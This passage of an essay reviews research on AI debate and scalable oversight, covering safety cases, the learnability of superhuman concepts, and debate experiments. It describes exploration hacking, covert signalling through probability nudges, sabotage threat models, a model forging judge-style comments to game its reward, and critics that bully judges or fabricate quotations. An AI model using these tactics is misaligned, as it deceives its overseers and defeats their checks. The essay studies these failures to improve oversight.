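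Soundness still gives the prover a reason to look for a better argument, which a rule of ignoring long arguments does not. In the code example, a coder might put all the logic into one huge function that surely contains bugs nobody can point to. Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. To earn a reward, she has to supply enough tests that the code probably works even if Bob doubts each test. A good software reviewer would ask for roughly the same thing, but the equivalent for a legal contract or an economic policy is less clear.

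Safety in this sense also has a drawback. A developer whose model gets no reward for correct translations or good research plans will be tempted to train it for those tasks in some other way, without this safety guarantee.

### What else a safety case needs

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In 2025, UK AISI sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, using prover-estimator debate as the example training method. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It might run for 12 hours, do work that would take people one or two weeks, and send back a paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

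The sketch rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game about as well as it can.
2. A model that plays this well gives mostly correct answers.
3. Its error rate will not rise much once it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

Theorems about debate mainly support the second claim. The first claim could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying some good strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep humans from learning about it. UK AISI doesn't know how to rule this out. One of its ideas is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that the debaters weren't withholding good strategies.

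To support the third claim, the developers would keep holding debates about the agent's answers and actions while it works, and keep training it on the results. The fourth claim depends on how much harm a few errors can do. The sketch assumes that every error is as harmful as the model could make it, then argues that sabotage would take more bad actions than the model can get away with.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a second theorem for the case where Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then finds a nearly best reply. Alice then answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided her arguments are stable and provable on all but a fraction ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ of them. If ε is 1 per cent, up to 5 per cent of her answers may be wrong. An agent that takes 2,000 actions in a run could then take 100 bad ones, which might well ruin a research project. Even for this guarantee, her arguments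 must be stable and provable on all but one in about 1,100 questions if any two of three true subclaims are enough at each of five levels, and on all but one in 72,900 if all three are needed.

UK AISI concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The argument also doesn't apply where a single action could be disastrous, because continued training corrects a model only after it has made mistakes.

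### Errors at the leaves

The theorems take human answers as correct, so a consistent bias at the leaves is a problem, though random mistakes may average out over many debates. Charlie Steiner, a commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, asked what happens if people always rate gloomy claims as improbable and cheerful ones as probable. Alice writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so she could choose subclaims on which people's judgements contradict each other. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the human or for being inconsistent. Irving called this a big issue and gave the example of using AI to do safety research, where people love to be optimistic that a new scheme might work.

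Terms that change meaning cause similar trouble. UK AISI warns that a prover could define a term differently in different subclaims, much as the debaters in the physics experiments did with "the iceberg". A judge who sees only one leaf wouldn't notice. Cross-examination prevents this, but according to UK AISI, prover-estimator debate doesn't. The corrected protocol asks a copy of Alice who hasn't seen the debate for the material behind each leaf, so her leaves have to fit a single proof, but this presumably doesn't stop a term from changing meaning higher up in the argument.

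One possible remedy is to let Bob overrule some human answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Bob commits to a rule that selects questions on which he distrusts human judgement, up to a fraction ε of all questions, and he can rewrite the answers to those. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that would survive any set of errors of that size. A rule covering every possible question is too long to write down, so the debaters instead ask a frozen copy of Bob whether it would select a given question.

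The fraction of questions people get right depends heavily on which questions count. People might be right about 99 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer towards questions that nobody would normally ask, and people could be wrong about most of those.

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when many of the questions people would have to judge have no known right answers. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers, which would give some idea of how often ordinary judges are wrong. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the task they care about, then lower it a little. This second method doesn't measure how often judges are wrong, and Irving admitted that it sets ε "not based on what's safe, but based on what is competitive".

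Wei Dai also suspected that the rule would give Bob too much power. Suppose ε is 1 per cent and the debate is about one particular bridge. Questions about that bridge are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob could reject every human answer about it, and Alice would lose however good her argument was. Irving's reply didn't address this. Counting the fraction only among the leaf claims of the argument being judged would limit how many answers Bob could reject. But if those claims all depend on a concept that the judge has misunderstood, the judge may be wrong about most of them, which is far more than a small ε allows.

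### What else the judge learns from a debate

Even when the verdict is correct, the debaters influence what else the judge comes to believe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a prover can show this with many pieces of evidence. If she also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage, she can choose the evidence that suggests it. She wins honestly, but nobody has examined the claim about maintenance.

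Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice gives a probability for each step of a long computation. If she knows the answer to some other yes-or-no question, she can raise all her probabilities by a tiny amount when that answer is yes and lower them by the same amount when it is no. The probabilities determine the random choices in the debate, so the record of the debate carries information about that answer.

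In the most stable case they consider, a nudge of less than 1/2,400 changes her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. The information in the record grows with the number of steps and with the square of the nudge, until the secret is fully revealed. With a nudge close to 1/2,400, revealing the whole secret would take on the order of six million steps. That is a lot for one debate, but the protocol was designed for long computations. A less stable computation would need even more steps because the permitted nudges are smaller.

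The paper measures only how much the record reveals about the hidden question, not whether a judge would notice it or be misled. It also doesn't prove the result for prover-estimator debate. But there too the prover writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list hidden information in subclaims as an open problem.

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob object to a steady drift across many steps, as well as to an error in a single step. With a window of 256 steps, he could catch nudges of 1/2,400. A prover who drifts by a detectable amount then wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest prover with a true claim still wins at least three in five. Catching smaller nudges requires longer windows and more checking by the judge. The test also detects only errors in the same direction, so Alice could presumably evade it by raising some probabilities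 and lowering others in a pattern agreed with whoever will read the record.

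## Whether people can learn or state the concepts of superhuman systems

Prover-estimator debate, like the older forms, ends with a claim that a person has to judge. If a system reasons with concepts that people lack, they can judge its claims only if they can learn those concepts or if the system can put its reasons in terms they already know. There is some evidence on both possibilities, but most of it comes from concepts that people already had. The main exception is a study of chess.

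### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that it still learned to represent many of the concepts human players use. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis, since two very different kinds of learners formed many of the same summaries of the game. But the researchers were looking for known human concepts, so they could not tell how many others AlphaZero had.

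Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for the others. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge: something concise that one player can teach another and that helps the learner solve new problems. In AlphaZero's network, they represent a concept as a direction v in its activations, the thousands of numbers it computes about a position. They found candidates in three steps:

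1. They picked positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The ideas needed there were probably ones that AlphaZero learned late in training.
2. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered.
3. They looked for a v that uses as few of the network's numbers as possible and satisfies v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t. Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations in the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ for those in a worse one.

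The product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition identifies something that AlphaZero's plan increases, such as the activity of its pieces. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

Many candidate concepts are already known to players or apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero. They chose a version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Students learned much more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The teachability test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

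A second filter tested for novelty. When the network processed AlphaZero's games, the activations in one late layer varied in 8,269 independent directions, about 5 per cent more than the 7,857 for grandmasters' games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than those from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters. Human players may already know some of the concepts that passed, because the test measures novelty relative to human games and a grandmaster can know an idea that rarely comes up in them.

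Four grandmasters who hold or have held a world championship title then took part. Each tried to solve four puzzles per concept for three or four concepts, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
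|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 per cent correct to 47 per cent. Of the 13 concepts tested, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. With this mix of results, the usual calculation across concepts would give at least about 0.3. A gain of 0.85 would still be unlikely to come from chance alone.

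The grandmasters' improvement may not have come entirely from learning the concepts. The study compared the student networks with networks trained on random positions, but it had no comparison group for the grandmasters. Seeing a dozen strange moves by AlphaZero might have encouraged them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that players at this level look for unusual ideas anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

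The five concepts without a gain are only weak evidence that people can't learn some of AlphaZero's concepts. Each player had only about four test puzzles per concept and limited time, and some puzzles may have been harder than others. A bigger limitation is that the first filter would have discarded any concepts that take thousands of examples to teach, so no grandmaster would have seen them. The study therefore shows that people can probably learn some superhuman concepts, but it doesn't show what share.

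### Learning a concept without being able to state it

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, so that Black pushes a pawn to drive it away, and then retreats to e3. The pawn move slightly weakens Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose.

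In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn push in front of White's own king. The grandmaster called one of the puzzle's ideas "not natural". This player solved none of the first four puzzles for the concept but, after studying them, solved two of four new ones.

It is hard to say what the two puzzles have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends and often improving the placement of the pieces, but warn that this description may be incomplete. They also linked it statistically to known concepts such as space (how much of the board a side controls). Every part of the plan is familiar to a strong player, and what seems new is how and when AlphaZero combines the parts. This supports the shared-concepts claim, since a new combination of old ideas should be easier to learn than a wholly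 new idea.

Debaters have to make claims, however, and the grandmasters learned from examples. A debater who relied on this concept would have to show the judge positions until the judge learned to recognize it. The teacher in the study was honest and much stronger than the students, but a dishonest debater could choose examples that teach a slightly wrong concept, and the judge would have no definition to check them against.

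The students were also among the best players in the world. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could understand what lies just beyond it. A debate judge, by contrast, usually knows far less than the debaters.

### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should give such concepts names. They assume that humans and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. For example, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name to remind people that it probably differs from the human concept of sentiment.

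They consider the objection that existing words are enough because a new concept can always be described at greater length. They accept that this may be possible, but ask the reader to imagine having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". A speaker without the word also couldn't use it to build others, such as "houseboat".

Naming a concept could greatly shorten the arguments in a debate. Suppose a concept takes 200 words to explain and an argument uses it 50 times. Explaining it every time takes 10,000 words, while explaining it once and using a one-word name 50 times takes 250. But a judge who sees only one leaf claim, and doesn't already know the name, still has to learn what it means. Hewitt and colleagues likewise distinguish between having a word to refer to a concept and understanding it.

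A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. To add a word, the researchers adjust its numbers until the model responds to it as intended, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. People can then use the word in ordinary requests. Two of the new words control how long and how varied the model's answers are, which are concepts people already had. A third stands for what the model itself treats as a good answer. It is closer to a machine concept, although people have their own idea of a good answer to compare it with.

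One can ask the model what such a word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), the model answers a questionnaire about what answers of the named kind are like or how it would plan one, and a second model, Gemini, summarises the replies. In one test, the researchers trained a new word to make the model give incorrect answers, starting from the numbers for the unrelated word "single" so that the word's origin gave no hint of its meaning. The summary correctly reported that the word leads to incorrect answers.

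This result is useful for supervision because the model described a behaviour that training had attached to a meaningless word. But the researchers knew the right description in advance and could state it in ordinary English. They could not have checked a description of a concept that nobody knew. The method also relies on the model describing its concepts honestly.

New words also seem to combine well. The 2025 study trained words for three properties of an answer and found that they controlled several properties at once better than showing the model a few examples did. The advantage was largest for the most complex property. If this held for concepts that people lack, a debater could use the new words in ordinary sentences. So far, the experiments have tested only properties that people can name.

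### Whether models converge with one another

If capable models all converged on one set of concepts and people used it too, new words would mostly be unnecessary. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* in 2024. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) describes the hypothesis as the idea that networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even if one processes images and another text. This would suggest that they are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

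One way to measure this is to compare neighbours. For example, an image model might receive 1,000 photographs and a language model their captions. Each model places its items in a space where similar items are close together. For a photograph of a husky, researchers can find its ten nearest neighbours in the image model and count how many of their captions are also among the ten nearest to the husky's caption in the language model. If the two models arranged the items in unrelated ways, the overlap would be about 1 per cent. Other measures compare the distances between all pairs of items.

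Large models can score well on such measures without being more alike. They have more layers, for instance, and researchers often report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs to choose from, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data so that photographs no longer matched their captions, and measuring how much similarity remained.

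*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after the correction, the growth in similarity with model size largely disappeared on the global measures but remained on the measures based on neighbours. Larger models were increasingly similar in which items they placed nearest to each other, but not in how far apart they placed them. In the example, both models might place a malamute next to the husky but differ in how much further away they place a cat.

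Researchers still dispute what this means. After experiments on dozens of vision and language models, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can remove a global trend when applied to the best match over all layers, so models may be converging globally after all. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence between models "already overwhelming", but says there is no consensus on what they are converging to.

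*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured agreement between models may reflect accidental correlations in the data. The networks that learned to recognise huskies by the snow would agree about which photographs belong together, but this wouldn't show whether their concept was "husky" or "husky or anything else in the snow". The paper suggests that researchers could only tell which by looking at how a model uses the representation in its tasks.

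If the convergence is real, a critic in a debate is more likely to understand an argument written by a different model, but the judge may still not understand it.

### Whether models converge with people

The case for convergence with people also requires that brains share the representation models converge on. Huh and colleagues mentioned the link with brains only in passing, according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), which sets out a prediction. If size, ability and training on several kinds of data push models towards a single representation of reality, and brains share it, then models that are larger, more capable or trained on more kinds of data should match brain activity more closely.

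A close match between a model's representations and human brain activity would support the claim that the model has the concepts people have. But it can't show what other concepts the model has, because a person's brain activity reflects only the concepts that person uses. For example, a physicist and a child might represent a bouncing ball in much the same way, and comparing those representations wouldn't show what the physicist knows about energy.

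The similarity between models and people may also have peaked or be about to peak. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this similarity may have seemed to grow while models were catching up with people, as they went from barely writing a paragraph to writing poetry and code. But they expect it to shrink again as models become superhuman, because such models can do things that people don't yet know how to do. They also point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change a model's response, and that nobody knows how to reason about why.

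A system can have superhuman abilities without using concepts that people lack, which somewhat weakens this argument. A chess program can beat every human using ordinary chess concepts and a very fast search. Schut and colleagues list computing power as one possible source of superhuman ability, alongside new ways of reasoning with old knowledge and knowledge that people lack. Only the last clearly requires new concepts. How far the overlap shrinks therefore depends on the source of a model's advantage, which measurements of neighbours among photographs and captions don't address.

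### The part of a model's thinking that has words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside language models to identify the concepts that a model is using and could put into words, even if it never does so. They mainly studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, h, for every position in the text. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in this list affects what the model says at that position or later. They averaged the effect over many positions in 1,000 prompts:

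J_ℓ = 𝔼[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t.

Here ℓ is the layer, t is the position of the change and t′ is the position where its effect appears. J_ℓ, combined with the model's rule for selecting words, gives a direction for every word in the vocabulary. If the numbers at some layer point strongly in the direction for "spider", the model is disposed to output "spider" if the occasion arises. The researchers use the term *J-space* for what a small number of these directions can express.

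The model is ready to output these words, and it also uses them to reason. When given a sentence to complete about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, it outputs "eight". "Spider" appears in its J-space at the middle layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the output changed to "six". In Sonnet 4.5, such swaps changed the answer as intended 70 per cent of the time across 50 questions with an unstated middle step.

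The J-space never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations. To test whether the rest mattered for reasoning, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's full representation of the middle step into the part inside the J-space and the much larger part outside it. Over 90 questions, swapping the inside part changed the answer 61 per cent of the time. Swapping the outside part changed it 28 per cent of the time, but only 6 per cent when they stopped that part from influencing the J-space.

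Other tasks hardly depended on the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's J-space as it read a Spanish passage, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. But when they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. Anthropic reports that in a broader test, Claude could still interact normally without its J-space but lost its higher-order abilities.

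The model can sometimes move information into the J-space when it needs to report that information. Given a text with lines of a certain width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, although no number appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer to 65 but did not affect where it broke its lines.

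When a model works something out in several steps, it seems to do so largely through concepts it could name. This helps debate, because those are the steps a debater would have to defend. But much of the model's skill lies outside such reasoning. A model that reports a line's length as 46 hasn't explained how it arrived at the number, though a judge can check it by counting. A translator who renders an adverb as "reluctantly" could likewise report only the word, which the judge can't check that way.

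The 10 per cent figure doesn't measure how much of the model's knowledge people can understand. Variance measures how much the numbers fluctuate, and a large fluctuation may encode routine information such as the part of speech of the current word. Some of the computation outside the J-space may also have a good English description that the model can't give.

The study covers only concepts that people already have. In its basic form, the method can detect only concepts that match a single word in the model's vocabulary. Any other concept would count as outside the J-space, even if the model reasoned with it all the time. The part outside the J-space had little influence on reasoning when the model answered questions about spiders, countries and simple sums, which need no new concepts. Its influence could be quite different for a question that only a superhuman system can answer.

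### Proofs that a computer has checked

In mathematics, people can trust a result without understanding it if a computer has checked the proof. In August 2026 Quartz reported that OpenAI's model Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each open for at least ten years. OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript and proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

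To prove a theorem in Lean, someone first states it formally, with a precise definition of every term. The proof then has to derive the theorem from axioms and earlier theorems. A person can postpone part of a proof by writing "sorry" in its place, and Lean will accept the file with a warning. Quartz reported that OpenAI's ten proofs contain no "sorry".

According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model produced the mathematical arguments, and people helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs. Some of the results settle two problems that Paul Erdős posed in extremal graph theory, the study of how many connections a network can have before it must contain a given pattern. Mathematicians already know what the problems mean, so confirming that the formal statements match them is much easier than checking the proofs.

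Without a formal proof, the judge needs expertise. In February 2026 OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems chosen by leading mathematicians. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that answers to such problems are hard to verify without expert review. The reviewers have to follow the concepts in the argument, and they may miss an error for years, as mathematicians did with Kempe's map-colouring proof.

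People can check a proof without understanding it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by having a computer work through nearly 2,000 cases. Many mathematicians were dissatisfied, partly because they couldn't check the cases by hand and partly because the proof gave them little idea of why four colours are enough. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean. This removed almost all reasonable doubt that the theorem was true, but the proof still relied on a long list of cases.

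If a debate is only about whether a theorem is true, the judge doesn't need to learn the ideas behind the proof, because a Lean file can pass the checker without anybody learning anything from it. Learning those ideas matters when the judge wants to know something the theorem doesn't state, such as whether the same method would work on a related problem. The grandmasters in the chess study had to solve new puzzles, which is some evidence that they had learned an idea.

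The ten proofs solve problems that people had failed to solve, but they don't necessarily use concepts beyond human ones. They may combine known methods in ways nobody had tried, as AlphaZero seems to do with chess ideas. If they do contain new concepts, the formal versions have to define them in terms of older ones. A mathematician can trace each definition back to familiar notions, although this may take a long time and won't explain why the concept was worth defining. As with Ramanujan's continued fraction, the proof may also omit the intuition that led the model to it.

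This makes mathematics an unusually favourable case. In translation or economic policy, a model's concepts may have no definitions, so the judge would have to learn them from examples, as the grandmasters did, or trust the model's description of them.

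## Whether weaker judges reach the truth in experiments

Researchers can't score an experiment on questions that no human can answer, so they use questions whose answers they know and recruit judges who don't know them. Michael calls this sandwiching, because the judge knows less than the model and an expert knows more. If debate brings non-experts up to the level of experts, it might also help experts supervise a model that surpasses them. But judges can know less than a model in several ways, and most experiments have used the one least relevant to reasoning that does not fit human concepts.

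### Splitting up programs and books

Ought tested task decomposition with people before language models could do many of the subtasks. In relay programming, programmers took turns working on one puzzle for about ten minutes each, starting from the notes and code that earlier programmers had left. Wentworth read the results as support for his pessimism about dividing up intellectual work.

The work passed along a chain, so nobody could hand a subquestion to someone else and wait for the answer, as people in an HCH tree can. That made the test harsh, but it was also lenient because a programmer can run the code she inherits to see whether it works, which someone who inherits half of an economic policy can't do.

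In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied decomposition to summarising whole books, a task that a model could do. A version of GPT-3 summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until it produced a summary of the whole book. People could train the model at each level by reading only the text it was summarising. For about 5 per cent of the books, the model's summary was as good as one written by a person.

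Wu and colleagues showed that people can train a model on a task without doing the whole task themselves. But book summaries are hard to supervise mainly because books are long, and an ordinary reader can understand each passage. The method also has the weakness Wentworth expects. A detail in chapter 2 may matter only because of something in chapter 30, and if the first summary omits it, nobody working from that summary can recover it. Current models can read a whole book at once, so this task no longer needs splitting.

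### What a hidden text tests

Most debate experiments from 2022 to 2024 used multiple-choice questions about long texts that the debaters had read and the judge had not. They usually compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, and that answer is wrong half the time.

Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns in 2022 and found no significant benefit. Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer debates, hiring half of New York University's debate team to take part. The debaters could show the judge quotations guaranteed to be genuine. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in consultancies came from advisers obscuring relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out.

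In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models. As the debaters became more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models as judges.

| Study | Task | Judges | What the judges lacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, 2022 | Questions about long texts | People | A full reading of the text | No significant gain |
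| Michael, 2023 | Questions about short stories | People | The text | 84% correct with debate, 74% with consultancy |
| Khan, 2024 | Questions about short stories | People and weaker models | The text | People: 88% with debate, 60% without help. Models: 76% and 48% |
| Kenton, 2024 | Texts, mathematics, code, logic and other subjects | Weaker models | The text in some tasks, skill in the others | Gains with hidden texts, mixed results otherwise |

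Training also helped when the text was hidden. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained against each other, but training consultants produced no similar gain.

Hiding a text from the judge creates a gap in information, which debate can close without the judge having to follow reasoning that does not fit human concepts. Suppose the question is why a woman in a story sold her boat. One debater says the woman needed the money and quotes the sentence in which she pays her brother's debts. The judge only has to read it. A short argument exists, the other debater can search the whole story for something that contradicts it, and everyone knows what a debt is. Debate could work perfectly on such questions and still fail for a model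 that translates an adverb as "reluctantly" but cannot say why.

A judge has a gap in skill when she can see the whole problem and the proposed answer but can't tell whether the answer is right. She has a gap in concepts when she also doesn't understand the terms the debater would naturally use to explain it. Only experiments with one of these gaps test whether a model can turn its knowledge into steps the judge can check. The 2024 DeepMind study was the first of the four to look closely at a gap in skill, and in that setting debate no longer helped reliably.

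### Training debaters against a weaker judge

In a July 2026 research update, Wells and colleagues reported on reinforcement learning with debates about competition mathematics. One copy of a model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. All three could see the problem, so the judge's only disadvantage was lower skill. The proposed solutions became more accurate over training, although nobody gave the proposer the right answers.

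But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. It used strong language to call solutions incomplete, whether or not they were, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposer can improve even under such a poor judge, as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. Suppose it accepts 10 per cent of correct solutions and 2 per cent of incorrect ones. The judge wrongly rejects most correct solutions, but it is still five times as likely to accept a correct solution as an incorrect one.

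In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (August 2026) think that the problems in that experiment were too easy for the model, and that this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by limiting how long it could reason. Kenton and Janzer's team used harder problems and a more capable model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash family, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. They compared debate with RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), in which the judge scores each solution without hearing a critic.

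Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by adding comments to its solutions that looked as if the judge had written them. About 30 per cent of the way through training, it did this in roughly 90 per cent of its solutions. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent. The stability may matter more than the small gain at the peak, because on a task without known answers, developers couldn't see when accuracy started to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training.

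This worked only because Kenton and colleagues limited each criticism to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in a blog post about the paper that accuracy would then collapse. Even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that flaws were catastrophic. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads debaters to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

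Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very troubled by a dishonest critic. They compare it to a defence lawyer making the strongest possible case, and they keep only the proposer's first answer after training. This is a reasonable way to train a good proposer, but it means better answers are no evidence that the judge followed a sound argument.

Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the true answers. A critic that only had to label solutions as correct or incorrect learned to do so accurately, but one that had to convince the judge of the right verdict improved slowly. So a model can learn to recognise a wrong solution well before it can persuade a weaker model that it is wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the slow improvement may reflect a stubborn or erratic judge, and it doesn't show that no convincing argument existed.

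The judge was also not much weaker than the model. It could solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself, and it had learned from similar data, so the two probably shared most of their concepts. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer answer the criticism then raised accuracy considerably, nearly to the level the normal judge achieved without that extra turn.

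The experiment's rules made one advantage of debate hard to see. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was. Even if the critic exposed a bad step, the judge might still have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer happened to be right. In the pull request dispute, by contrast, checking one library version was enough.

#### Whether the critic needs training

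Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated them in 2026 by choosing among many samples. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. A weaker model estimated how likely the proposer was to win each debate. Picking the solutions with the highest estimates imitates what training would reward in the proposer, and picking the criticisms with the lowest estimates imitates what it would reward in the critic.

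On programming problems, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, because the judge rated some wrong solutions highly. Adding a critic reversed this effect. Using the most effective of ten critic arguments instead of an ordinary one made no measurable difference. A reply from the proposer raised accuracy further on grid puzzles and programming but lowered it on formal proofs.

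If this result holds up, much of the benefit comes from a second opinion rather than from two opponents pushing each other to find better arguments, which the theory of debate depends on. However, the main experiments covered only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment couldn't rule out a small effect. The critic also had no hidden space to reason in. It often announced several flaws and withdrew them before it found a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it.

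There is less evidence on the newer rules designed to cope with obfuscated arguments. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on long texts with checkable answers. They call the problem they studied incentive misalignment, although they had set the rewards to fit the theory's assumptions.

### Judges who see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with a judge less skilled than the debaters, without training any of the models. A strong model proposed an answer, and a copy of it agreed or disagreed. A weaker model from the same family, which saw the whole problem, then decided whether the answer was correct.

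The largest gaps were on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from example grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 per cent of them alone, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5 per cent, and its judge, Opus 4.5, solved 28.8 per cent. Both judges were about 11 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after hearing only the proposer, according to the June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026).

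This is some of the best evidence that a judge can check what it couldn't have found. The critic could briefly refute a wrong answer by pointing to an inconsistency in a grid or, in the programming tasks, to an input on which the program failed. The existence claim therefore looks sound for problems like these, though one would expect it to hold for them.

Debate didn't help every pair of models. Elasky and colleagues found that it worked when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. Weaker judges tended just to summarise them. Irving and Askell (2019) made a similar prediction in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, that debate might amplify good judgement in judges above some level of ability and bias in those below it. They called this only an intuition, and a handful of model pairs can't show where any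 such level is.

Even the stronger judges often seem to have followed the critic. On programming problems, one judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 88 per cent when the critic was right and 47 per cent when the critic was wrong. The critic was probably wrong more often on harder questions, which would explain part of the difference, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges often accepted the critic's conclusions without properly checking them.

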